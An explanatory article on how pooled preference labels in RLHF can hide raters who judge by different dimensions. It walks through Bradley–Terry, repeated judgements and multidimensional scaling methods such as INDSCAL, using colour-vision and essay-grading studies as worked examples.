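# Detecting when preference annotators judge by incompatible dimensions

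## What a pooled preference label assumes, and how judgements become a map

In preference annotation, people judge the outputs of an AI system, most often by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. These people are called annotators, or raters, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect these labels in large numbers, some to rank systems against each other, as the public voting site LM Arena does, and others to train systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model is trained on the labels to give any output a single score, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

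Both uses depend on pooling, which means combining the labels of many annotators as if one judge had given them all. This works well enough when annotators look for the same things and differ only through slips of attention. A single score can't represent differences in what they look for, so pooling works badly when some judge by accuracy and others by warmth, or when some want long answers and others short ones. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods that psychologists applied to colours and sounds long before RLHF, can recover people's evaluative dimensions, the qualities by which they tell things apart. The main difficulty, then and now, is distinguishing real differences between raters from noise.

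### From choices to scores

The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score s, and it makes the probability that A beats B depend on nothing except the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 2 give the same probabilities as 101 and 102. To train a reward model, a developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over the whole dataset.

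The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single score for each option determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator gave which label. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) turns this into an exact condition on the data. For example, if the odds that people prefer A to B are 3 to 2 and the odds that they prefer B to C are 2 to 1, the odds that they prefer A to C must be 3 to 1. Human choices need not meet this condition. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which happens when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

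Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the single shared scale the "preference homogeneity assumption". They prove that a mixture of judges who each follow Bradley–Terry does not in general follow it as a group, and they give an example of what pooling can do. Three equally large groups read short, medium and long summaries. One group wants length and values the three at 0, 1 and 4. Another wants brevity and values them at 4, 1 and 0. The remaining group mildly prefers the medium summary, at 0, 1 and 0. Averaged over the groups, the medium summary comes last, with 1 point against 1.33 for each of its rivals. Yet it wins the pooled vote against either of them, by 50.3% to 49.7%, since a preference three times as strong only moves a person's vote from 73% to 95%. A pooled model therefore puts first the summary that nobody strongly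 wants. The percentages in this example also happen to satisfy the odds condition exactly, so an analyst who checked the model's fit would find no fault with it. (Whether the average is the right target is a separate matter. It presumes that one group's 4 points are worth the same as another's.)

A pooled Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as chance. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects that several answers may be valid at once. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether chatbot responses were acceptable, with three responses and three judges per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two judges, so a rule that keeps a single winner discards another answer with majority support. This figure is weaker evidence of real divergence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if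 they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had the same result. People who accept the same two answers also aren't disagreeing. The participants' written reasons for their ratings are probably stronger evidence than the count.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps for pairs on which annotators split and pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Bradley–Terry implies a gap of only 0.41 points for a 60–40 split. Many datasets don't even allow this training, because they lack the individual labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that annotators may weigh accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone differently, but the major public datasets keep one label per item, either because only one person judged it or because the compilers merged several judgements.

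### Two populations, one table

Suppose many people choose between answers A and B, and 60% of the choices go to A. This could happen because 60% of people always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B, or because every person picks A with probability 0.6 each time. Both cases give the same pooled table and the same Bradley–Terry score.

More voters do not help. A million new people giving one label each would fix the 60% more precisely and leave the two populations as hard to tell apart as before. Asking the same people a second time settles it:

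| Two judgements by the same person | Population one | Population two |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 60% | 36% |
| B both times | 40% | 16% |
| One of each | 0% | 48% |

The right-hand column assumes that a person's second choice is independent of the first. Someone who remembers an earlier choice and repeats it to be consistent will look like a member of population one, so repeated questions need to be spaced apart.

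A developer should handle the two populations differently. In population one, a chatbot that always gives A lets down the same four users in ten every time, while one that could tell which kind of user it had would please everybody. Adapting to the user wouldn't help in population two, because there are no distinct kinds of user to treat differently.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study the general case, where people also differ in how strongly they prefer one answer. They cite a proof that one comparison per person cannot recover the ranking of systems by average utility, however many people take part, and they show that repeated comparisons can. With a good method, the number of repeats needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two systems,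 so each tenfold reduction in the gap adds the same number of repeats. Existing data still fall short. LM Arena's January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not necessarily repeats. However, Shirali and colleagues report that pairing each label with one more from the same annotator is enough for a first correction to the training objective.

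*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a more pessimistic result, that finite data from pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the distribution of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The two results concern different targets, since a ranking by average utility requires much less information than a full account of what each type of annotator wants.

Real annotators probably fall somewhere between the two populations, and some fall outside both. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-identical exchanges that the same annotator had scored more than once in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale. In about one pair in five, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return. It is hard to believe that those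 scores reflect any preference. In the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice, so nobody can say how common such inconsistency is there.

### Weight, direction and dimension

Repeated judgements can establish that two annotators differ in a stable way. They do not show what the difference consists in. Take a pair of chatbot answers to a medical question. Answer A is more accurate (8 out of 10, say, with 3 for warmth) and answer B is warmer (5 for accuracy, 7 for warmth). Four raters choose between them:

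| Rater | How the rater judges | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 × accuracy + warmth | 19 | 17 | A |
| Tom | accuracy + 2 × warmth | 14 | 19 | B |
| Ruth | 2 × accuracy − warmth | 13 | 3 | A |
| Karim | warmth only | 3 | 7 | B |

Ines and Tom use the same dimensions but give them different importance, which is a weight difference. Ines and Ruth have a direction difference, because Ines likes warmth and Ruth finds it cloying. Two raters who both like some warmth but want different amounts of it also differ in direction. Karim cannot check medical facts and ignores accuracy, so he has a dimension difference with the other three.

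The labels show almost none of this. Tom and Karim choose B for different reasons, while Ines and Ruth both choose A although they want opposite things. The raters' differences would show in their responses to a new answer that is as accurate as A and as warm as B. Ines and Tom would prefer it to both A and B. Karim would like it exactly as much as B. Ruth would still prefer A, because the extra warmth makes the answer worse for her. A weight difference leaves room for an answer that suits both raters, at least until accuracy and warmth conflict. There is much less room when raters have a direction difference on a quality that matters a great deal. Two groups have incompatible judgement structures when differences of any of these kinds are so large that no single score orders the outputs acceptably for both.

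Annotators' instructions alone can produce such differences. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can be consistent from one day to the next, so repeating items will not expose the problem. A clearer question may be the sensible remedy here, whereas a real clash of values calls for a different one, such as separate models for separate groups.

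### What raters notice and what they want

Similarity judgements show which qualities a rater notices, while preference judgements show which qualities she wants. Tom and Ruth may well agree that answers A and B are very different, largely because of warmth, but disagree about which is better. A map of similarity judgements would then look the same for both raters and would not show that their preferences run in different directions.

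Preference data have the opposite weakness. If nearly everyone rejects both a one-line answer and a ten-page one, a map drawn from preferences may place the two side by side, although no reader would confuse them. The map also leaves out qualities that raters notice but don't care about. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) describes ordinary MDS for similarities and a related method, unfolding, for preferences. Unfolding also places each rater on the map, at that rater's ideal point. Researchers who hope to recognise all three kinds of difference will usually want both similarity and preference judgements from the same people.

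### Drawing the map

MDS places items as points so that the distances between points match the judged dissimilarities. In Groenen and Borg's account of the idea behind it, a person compares two things dimension by dimension and adds the differences into one overall impression. The person reports only that impression, and the method works backwards from it to the dimensions.

The analyst begins with a table that gives a dissimilarity for every pair of items, so ten items need 45 entries. The entries can be direct ratings ("how different are these two answers, from 0 to 10?") or can come from how often people confuse the two items. In a classic 1957 experiment that Groenen and Borg describe, 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of signals, drawn from a set of 36, and said whether the two were the same. Each person judged 351 pairs. Listeners called B and C the same 37% or 38%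 of the time, depending on the order, but A and zero only 3% or 9%. A distance is the same in both directions, so the analyst averages the two orders before making the map.

Classical scaling, the oldest version of the method, then computes the map directly in three steps. Three answers, X, Y and Z, are enough to illustrate them. Suppose raters place X and Y 3 units apart, Y and Z also 3 apart, and X and Z 6 apart.

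1. Square every entry in the table. The rows become (0, 9, 36), (9, 0, 9) and (36, 9, 0).
2. Double-centre the result: from each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The row means are 15, 6 and 15 and the overall mean is 12, so the entry for X and Z becomes −½ × (36 − 15 − 15 + 12) = −9. The full table now reads (9, 0, −9), (0, 0, 0), (−9, 0, 9).
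3. Find the eigenvectors of this table, which are the independent directions along which its entries vary, and multiply each one by the square root of its eigenvalue, which measures how much variation lies in that direction. Here only one eigenvalue differs from zero. It is 18, and it gives the coordinates 3, 0 and −3.

The three answers lie on a line with Y in the middle, and the distances between them match the dissimilarities. The squared distance between two points equals the sum of their squared coordinates minus twice the product of the coordinates. Double-centring removes the squared terms and leaves the product term, from which the coordinates can be calculated. In matrix form, the centred table is −½JD²J, where D² is the table of squared dissimilarities and J is the matrix that subtracts means.

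Judgements by real people never fit perfectly. Some eigenvalues come out small or negative, and the analyst keeps the few largest positive ones. Classical scaling also reads a rating of 6 as exactly twice a rating of 3, which is a lot to ask of an impression. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, dropped that demand and required only that distances rise and fall in the same order as the dissimilarities. A computer starts from some arrangement of the points and moves them about to reduce the misfit, for which Kruskal's term is stress:

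stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, d̂ is the distance that the judgements call for, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. Some texts, including Groenen and Borg, omit the square root, so it helps to check which version a published figure uses. The search can also get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves but that isn't the best one, so analysts run it from many different starting points.

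Kruskal suggested a rough guide for stress values: 0.20 is poor, 0.10 fair, 0.05 good and 0.025 excellent. NCSS's manual *Multidimensional Scaling* reproduces the guide but warns against treating it as a rule. Whatever the quality of the data, stress tends to rise with the number of items and falls with each added dimension. The two-dimensional Morse map has a stress of 0.18, close to poor by Kruskal's guide, but its pattern is clear and makes physical sense.

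How many dimensions to keep is a matter of judgement. The usual practice is to add dimensions until another one barely lowers the stress, then ask whether the last one means anything. Keeping too few merges separate qualities, and keeping too many fits noise. A map can look orderly even when the data have no structure. If raters see no structure or answer at random, the dissimilarities are all nearly equal, and a two-dimensional solution arranges the points in concentric circles. Groenen and Borg advise users to check that the dissimilarities vary enough before interpreting the map.

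### Giving the axes a meaning

An ordinary MDS map shows only how far apart the points are. Rotating, flipping or sliding the whole map leaves every distance the same. Its horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no inherent meaning, and it is a mistake to name the horizontal axis after the points on the far right. On the Morse map, for example, signals get shorter along a diagonal from the upper left to the lower right, while the share of long beeps increases towards the top. These two directions are not at right angles.

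To find such directions without guesswork, analysts use property fitting. They take a property that they have measured separately, such as the number of words in each answer or an expert's mark for accuracy, and regress it on the coordinates of the map:

property = a + b₁ × (horizontal position) + b₂ × (vertical position)

The pair (b₁, b₂) gives the direction in which the property increases fastest. If b₁ is 3 and b₂ is 4, the arrow points up and to the right, about 53 degrees above the horizontal. The regression's R² is the share of the property's variation that the map accounts for. It indicates how far the name is justified, and rotating the map does not change it.

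Property fitting can produce a good fit by chance when the map has few answers. With eight answers in two dimensions, a property made of random numbers reaches an R² of about 0.29 on average, and an analyst who tries twenty properties will find some that fit much better. Correlated properties are also hard to tell apart. If the longer answers are also more accurate, the arrows for length and accuracy will nearly coincide, and the analyst cannot tell from the map which of the two the raters had in mind. The raters may also have judged by some other quality that nobody measured, which property fitting cannot test.

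Most studies average all their raters' dissimilarity tables before building a map, which pools the raters again. Suppose that half the raters notice only accuracy and the other half only warmth, and that they compare four answers: one with both qualities, one with neither, and two with one each. In the averaged table, answers that differ in one quality are half as far apart as answers that differ in both. Ordinal scaling places the four answers at the corners of a perfect square, with a stress of 0. The map has two dimensions, although each rater uses only one. To see that, an analyst has to keep the tables separate and fit a common map that is stretched or shrunk by individual weights for each rater. This method gave clear results early on with people who differ in colour vision.

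## Colour judgements by people with normal and deficient colour vision

Red–green colour deficiency is a good test for methods that look for differences between raters, because an eye examination can establish who has the condition without any similarity judgements. The analyst therefore knows the right answer in advance. A working method should separate deficient observers from normal ones and find that they differ in how they judge red and green.

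### Helm's ten chips

In the late 1950s the psychologist Carl Helm asked 14 people to judge how different ten colour chips looked from each other. Ten had normal colour vision and four were red–green deficient in varying degrees. They compared the chips in threes and judged how many times further apart one pair looked than another. The data are included in smacof, a free R package for MDS. According to its documentation page, *Helm's color data*, two of the 14 did the task twice, so there are 16 tables of dissimilarities, each covering the 45 pairs of chips.

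Helm analysed every person's table separately, and then the ten normal observers together. The normal observers' results were very similar to each other and close to the Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours in which the hues form a circle. The colour-deficient observers' maps had a shorter red–green axis. They also had more than two dimensions, which is harder to explain.

The shorter axis is the simplest kind of weight difference. An observer with deficient colour vision still sees some difference between a red chip and a green one, but it adds less to the overall impression. Separate maps make this awkward to measure because each can be rotated freely, so the analyst has to align them before comparing them.

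### One map with individual weights

The alternative is a single map for everybody, with a set of weights for each rater. Heiser (2016) credits the idea to Horan, who submitted it in 1964 but died before it was published in 1969. Bloxom (1968) described the same model in *Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*. Most people know it as INDSCAL (for "individual differences scaling"), after the method that J. Douglas Carroll and J. J. Chang published in 1970. They illustrated their method with judgements of sounds and nations, and Helm's colour data later became a standard example for it.

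The model gives the squared distance between items i and j for rater k:

d²(i, j, k) = Σᵣ w(k, r) × (x(i, r) − x(j, r))²

Here x(i, r) is the position of item i on dimension r, which is the same for all raters, and w(k, r) is the weight of dimension r for rater k. The sum runs over the dimensions. A rater's own map is the common map with each dimension stretched or shrunk by the square root of the rater's weight for it, so a weight of 0 removes the dimension from that rater's map.

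Three invented colour chips lie on a map whose first dimension is red–green and whose second is blue–yellow. Green is at (−3, −3), red at (6, −3) and yellow-green at (−3, 6). Nadia weights the two dimensions 0.9 and 0.1, while Colin weights them 0.1 and 0.9. Green and red differ by 9 on the first dimension and 0 on the second, so Nadia's squared distance between them is 0.9 × 81 = 72.9 and her distance is 8.5. Colin's squared distance is 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, so his distance is 2.8.

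| Pair | Common map | Nadia | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and red | 9.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Green and yellow-green | 9.0 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Red and yellow-green | 12.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Colin's judgements are roughly what one would expect from a severe red–green deficiency. Averaging the two raters' squared distances would give weights of (0.5, 0.5), which fit neither rater.

Doubling every position on a dimension and dividing all its weights by four leaves the distances unchanged, so software has to fix the spread of the map by convention. Such rescaling changes everyone's weights on that dimension by the same factor, so we can safely say that Nadia gives red–green nine times the weight that Colin does. It is less clear whether red–green matters more to Nadia than blue–yellow, because the answer depends on the convention and on which chips the experimenter chose. A rater who uses larger numbers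 throughout will also get larger weights on every dimension, unless the analyst first puts all the tables on the same scale.

### How the fitting works

The map and the weights are both unknown at the start, and finding them together is hard because the formula squares the map's positions. Carroll and Chang instead used alternating least squares to solve a different problem in which each unknown appears only once, a solution Heiser calls a "stroke of genius".

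1. Square and double-centre each rater's table, as in classical scaling. If the model holds, the entry for items i and j in rater k's table equals Σᵣ w(k, r) × x(i, r) × x(j, r).
2. Pretend that the two x's in this expression come from two different maps. Every entry is now a sum of products of three separate unknowns: a weight, a position on the first map and a position on the second.
3. Start from a guess at both maps and hold them still. Only the weights are now unknown, and an ordinary regression finds the values that minimise the squared error.
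4. Hold the weights and the second map still, and find the first map by regression. Then do the same for the second map.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error hardly falls any more. Because the tables are symmetric, the two maps normally end up the same apart from their scale, and the analyst can merge them and compute the weights one last time.

Step 3 is easy to check by hand for Nadia. After double-centring, her entry for green and red is −15.3 and her entry for green and yellow-green is 6.3. On the map, the products of the positions of green and red are −3 × 6 = −18 on the first dimension and −3 × −3 = 9 on the second. For green and yellow-green they are 9 and −18. Her weights must therefore satisfy two equations:

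−18w₁ + 9w₂ = −15.3

9w₁ − 18w₂ = 6.3

The solution is w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1. Real data give many more equations than weights, and no set of weights satisfies them all exactly, so the method needs regression.

No step can increase the error, so the procedure always converges, but analysts still need to try several starting points, as in ordinary MDS. The regressions can produce negative weights. A dimension can't be stretched by the square root of a negative number, so a clearly negative weight is a sign that the model doesn't suit that rater.

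### Why the axes can no longer rotate

Rotating the common map in INDSCAL preserves the distances on it, as in ordinary MDS, but changes which judgements the weights can reproduce. Suppose an analyst turns the three-chip map by 45 degrees. Green and red now differ by 6.4 on both dimensions, and so do green and yellow-green. For any weights a and b, the squared distance is therefore 40.5 × (a + b) for both pairs. Nadia's squared distances for these pairs are 72.9 and 8.1, so no weights on the rotated axes can reproduce her judgements.

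Differences between the raters therefore reveal the axes. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, call this property "dimensional uniqueness" and cite proofs of it by Harshman and Kruskal. The analyst can then only swap the dimensions or flip them end to end. If all raters had weights in the same ratio, though, the analyst could rescale the map until each rater's weights were equal, and rotation would be harmless again. Horan's earlier procedure averaged the raters' tables before computing the map, so it left the axes free to rotate, and he did not estimate the weights.

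In Helm's data, the ten observers with normal colour vision judged so much alike that their tables alone would probably have fixed the axes only loosely. Much of the variation that fixes the axes comes from the four observers with deficient colour vision, so a researcher who left them out as a nuisance would lose it.

The program returns a unique set of axes even for data that fit the model badly, so uniqueness does not guarantee that the axes mean anything. In Helm's case there is outside evidence that they do, because his analysis of each table separately had already found that the red–green axis was the shorter one.

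### What a refit of Helm's data adds

The statistician Jan de Leeuw refitted the 16 tables with two dimensions in *Individual Differences Multidimensional Scaling* (2019). His method also alternates between fitting the map and fitting the weights, but it minimises the misfit of the distances themselves. He compared three models: one map with no individual differences, INDSCAL, and the more flexible IDIOSCAL, which also lets each rater rotate the axes. The last column below gives the number of quantities each model can adjust, excluding those that do not affect the distances.

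| Model | Misfit | Free quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Same map for everybody | 0.078 | 17 |
| INDSCAL | 0.046 | 48 |
| IDIOSCAL | 0.043 | 62 |

(The misfit is a sum of squared errors, so Kruskal's guide to stress values does not apply to it.)

A more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler one, even when the extra flexibility only fits noise. If the observers differed only by chance, the 31 extra parameters in INDSCAL would lower the misfit to the 16 × 45 = 720 dissimilarities by roughly 4%. The actual drop was 41%. The 4% estimate treats the errors in the 720 values as independent, which they are not, because each observer judged the same chips in many combinations. Some of the drop could also come from observers who used larger or smaller numbers overall. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference.

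De Leeuw plotted the weights but did not tabulate them. His chart shows their square roots, which are the factors by which each observer's map is stretched. These lie roughly between 0.6 and 1.4 on both dimensions, so none is near zero. That makes sense for a group whose deficiencies varied in degree, and it means that Helm's observers differed far less than Nadia and Colin do.

He also calculated how far each observer's weights could move before the misfit rose by 0.2%. The resulting regions had nearly the same size and shape in all 16 tables, so the judgements determine the deficient observers' weights about as precisely as the normal observers'. A person's judgements could still change from one day to another, and Helm had little evidence on this because only one normal and one deficient observer repeated the task. Other colour researchers have retested observers with normal vision and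 found that their weights were stable.

### Dimensions that only some observers have

INDSCAL assumes that all raters share one map. Suppose a fourth chip has the same colour as the green one but a glossier surface. The two chips are at the same point on the shared map, so every term in the sum is 0 and the model gives a distance of 0 whatever weights an observer has. If an observer who notices gloss reports a distance of 8, all 8 units are counted as error.

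An analyst can add a gloss dimension on which the other observers have weights of 0. But if only one observer in fifty is sensitive to gloss, the extra dimension would barely lower the total misfit, and an analyst who follows the usual practice of stopping when the improvement becomes small would leave it out. The only sign of the dimension would then be that the model fits that observer badly. An example for *smacofIndDiff* in the smacof R documentation plots this misfit, called stress, as a bar chart for each of Helm's observers. A high bar has several possible causes, including careless answering. To tell carelessness from a dimension that only one person uses, the analyst needs to have the person repeat the judgements and then map that person's table separately.

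Helm's separate maps did contain extra dimensions for the deficient observers, but he thought these arose because the observers underestimated large distances, especially between red and green. If he was right, such dimensions should not be taken at face value. For example, if three points lie on a line with neighbouring points 3 apart, the outer two are 6 apart and one dimension is enough. If an observer reports 4 for the outer pair and 3 for the others, the distances form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. The second dimension comes from how the observer turns large differences into numbers, not from a new quality that the observer perceives. The matter is not settled, because some later researchers have argued that the extra dimensions in such observers' maps carry real information.

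The evidence for a private dimension is better in deuteranomaly, a form of colour deficiency that affects about 6% of men. Normal colour vision compares the signals of three types of cone in the retina, which are most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, explain that people with deuteranomaly are thought to rely on the short-wave cones and two slightly different types of long-wave cone. Two lights that have the same effect on all three normal cones can therefore have different effects on theirs. Bosten and colleagues found that these observers have a colour dimension that normal observers lack. An INDSCAL map built only from normal observers' judgements would omit that dimension, as would any map based on colours that did not vary along it.

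The number of dimensions also depends on how many items the observers compare and how many dimensions the analyst is willing to add. *Multidimensional Scaling of Large Chromatic Differences by Normal and Color-Deficient Subjects*, a Soviet study of 15 normal and four colour-deficient observers, found three dimensions, red–green, blue–yellow and white–black. Chang and Carroll (1980), in *Three are Not Enough*, applied INDSCAL to judgements by 45 observers, some normal and some with various deficiencies, who compared 26 chips that differed in hue, saturation and lightness. They argued for seven dimensions, give or take one. Experts disagree on the number even for colour, where physiology provides a check, so an analyst should be cautious about a fourth or fifth dimension in judgements of chatbot answers.

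### Weights and preferences

Similarity judgements do not show what raters want, even when the model includes a set of weights for each rater. INDSCAL's formula squares the difference between two items, so the result is the same whichever item comes first. An observer who loves red and one who loves green can therefore have identical weights. INDSCAL can detect differences in how much people notice a dimension, but not in which end of it they prefer.

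### Separate maps for separate viewpoints

Before INDSCAL there was a method that does not assume a common map. Tucker and Messick (1963), in *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, start from a table with one row for each pair of items and one column for each rater. Instead of averaging across the columns, they look for a small number of basic columns, or viewpoints, such that every rater's column is approximately a weighted sum of them. If one viewpoint is enough, an average does little harm. If two or more are necessary, the analyst plots the raters according to their weights on the viewpoints and picks a position of interest, such as the middle of a cluster. An imaginary rater at that position is an "idealized individual". The analyst works out the dissimilarities that this rater would report and draws an ordinary MDS map from them. Each idealized individual gets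 a separate map, with its own dimensions. (Latent-class scaling, a later method, infers groups of raters statistically.)

Helm and Tucker (1960), in *Individual Differences in the Structure of Color Perception*, tried this on colour judgements by nine normal and four deficient observers. When they plotted the observers in three dimensions, all the normal ones lay in one plane and all the deficient ones in another. The factoring did not use the diagnoses, and a random split into groups of nine and four would have only a 1 in 715 chance of matching them. This is probably the clearest sign that judgements alone can reveal a difference in background, at least when the difference is physiological and fairly large. The normal observers did not all fall at a single point, so they were not interchangeable.

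Tucker and Messick's own example is less clear-cut. They analysed similarity ratings of 20 political leaders by 39 students, chosen to include liberal and conservative supporters of both American parties. The first component, which mostly reflects the average rating, accounted for about 90% of the sum of squares. The second, third and fourth accounted for 1.2%, 0.9% and 0.7%. Tucker and Messick kept three components because the later values tailed off steadily, but the drop from the third to the fourth is small. The students' political backgrounds explain only part of the variation. Seven of the ten liberal Democrats had positive scores on the third component and eight of the ten liberal Republicans had negative ones, but all four political groups overlapped heavily on the second.

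Heiser quotes Carroll and Chang's criticism that the method is "little more powerful than doing separate scalings on the individual subjects". Each group's map can be rotated freely, so its horizontal axis need not correspond to the horizontal axis of another group's map. An analyst who wants to claim that two groups weight the same dimension differently has to establish that correspondence after the scaling.

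The method can also find too many viewpoints. Under the INDSCAL model, squared distances add up across dimensions, while Tucker and Messick add up the distances themselves. For the three pairs of chips in the earlier table, a rater who sees only red–green reports 9, 0 and 9, and a rater who sees only blue–yellow reports 0, 9 and 9. A third rater, who weights both dimensions at 0.5, reports 6.4, 6.4 and 9. Matching the first two of these numbers requires adding 0.71 times each of the other raters' distances, which gives 12.7 instead of 9 for the last pair. The method therefore needs a third viewpoint for this rater, although all three raters share one map and differ only in their weights.

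Differences in how people use a rating scale cause a similar problem. Tucker and Messick point out that if raters share a viewpoint but some add a constant to every rating, the table will appear to contain two viewpoints. Annotators who never use the bottom of a ten-point scale could appear to hold a separate viewpoint for this reason alone. The method does have an advantage over INDSCAL, because it gives each group its own map, which can include a dimension that only that group uses.

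### Letting each rater rotate the axes

IDIOSCAL, the most flexible model in de Leeuw's comparison, keeps the common map but drops the requirement that all raters use the same axes. In two dimensions, the squared distance for rater k becomes

d² = aₖΔ₁² + 2bₖΔ₁Δ₂ + cₖΔ₂²

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two items on each dimension. The middle term is new, and when b is 0 for every rater the model is INDSCAL again. A non-zero b allows for an observer whose weakest direction lies somewhere between the red–green and blue–yellow axes.

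However, the axes then have no fixed position. De Leeuw notes that any transformation of the common map can be cancelled by the opposite transformation of every rater's private adjustment, so infinitely many maps fit equally well. Carroll and Arabie describe intermediate models. Tucker's three-mode scaling builds each rater's adjustment from a small shared set, but it doesn't fix the axes either. Harshman's PARAFAC2 lets dimensions be correlated as long as the angle between them is the same for every rater. The uniqueness of PARAFAC2's axes was still a conjecture when Carroll and Arabie wrote.

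For Helm's observers, the extra freedom lowered the misfit by only a further 6%, of which about 2% would be expected from fitting noise. Those data may contain some real rotation, but the observers differ mostly in how they weight the dimensions.

This comparison is a useful check on INDSCAL, provided there are more than two raters. Two raters with full two-dimensional maps can always be placed on a set of axes where they differ only in weight. De Leeuw's other example has this problem, because he treated two groups of 21 people who had compared 16 rectangles as two single raters. INDSCAL and IDIOSCAL necessarily reached the same misfit, 0.0552. A researcher who averages annotators into two groups, say experts and laypeople, and then fits INDSCAL to the two tables cannot tell from the fit whether the groups share the same axes. The researcher needs at least one more table, and preferably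 a separate table for each annotator.

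## Essay graders from six professions

Essay graders have no equivalent of the eye test that confirms a colour deficiency, so researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, looked for differences in the grades themselves. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, using a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left each reader to decide what makes a paper good because they wanted to see the opinions that prevail in "uncontrolled grading".

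Unlike the similarity judgements in Helm's study, grades can reveal opposite preferences. If one reader enjoys ornate prose and another can't stand it, the first reader's grades will tend to rise as essays become more ornate, while the second's will tend to fall.

### How far apart the grades were

Diederich and colleagues found the extent of the readers' disagreement "disturbing". Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 means they placed the papers in the same relative positions and 0 means their grades were unrelated.

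The spread of grades is less alarming than it sounds, because 53 readers will produce more extreme grades than five would. Suppose readers' grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.31. A middling paper would then receive about eight different grades, and it would still receive about six at a much higher correlation of 0.70.

The correlation is more informative. It ignores severity, so a reader who marks every paper two grades lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague. It can also be converted into a rate of agreement on choices between two papers, the kind of choice that preference annotators make. Under the same bell-curve assumption, two readers who correlate at 0.31 would agree on the better of two randomly chosen papers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

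More than half the variability in the grades came from random error or from preferences peculiar to one reader. As with preference labels, separating the two requires repeated judgements by the same people, because correlations between readers cannot do it. In the remaining variability, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards.

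### Factoring readers instead of tests

Factor analysis usually starts from correlations between tests, computed across the people who took them. To find schools of thought among readers, the analyst instead computes correlations between readers across the papers they graded. Tucker and Messick later applied a comparable method to similarity ratings. The procedure has four steps.

1. Put the grades in a table with one row per paper and one column per reader, and correlate every pair of columns. With 53 readers there are 1,378 pairs.
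2. Look for a few factors that account for these correlations. Each reader k gets a loading a(k, f) on each factor f, which measures how closely the reader's grades follow that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between readers k and l should be close to Σ_f a(k, f) × a(l, f).
3. Rotate the factors until each reader has, as far as possible, one high loading and several low ones. As with an ordinary MDS map, many rotations fit the data equally well, so the analyst chooses one that is easy to interpret.
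4. Collect the written comments of the readers who load highly on the same factor, and name the factor after what those comments have in common.

Four invented readers show why this is worth the trouble. Their grades correlate as follows:

| | Alma | Boris | Chen | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Boris | 0.71 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Chen | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dora | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1 |

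The average of the six correlations is 0.31, but agreement varies widely between pairs. Alma and Boris would agree on the better of two papers about 75% of the time, while Alma and Chen would agree about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. Someone who saw only the average could not tell this panel from another panel of four in which every pair correlates at exactly 0.31.

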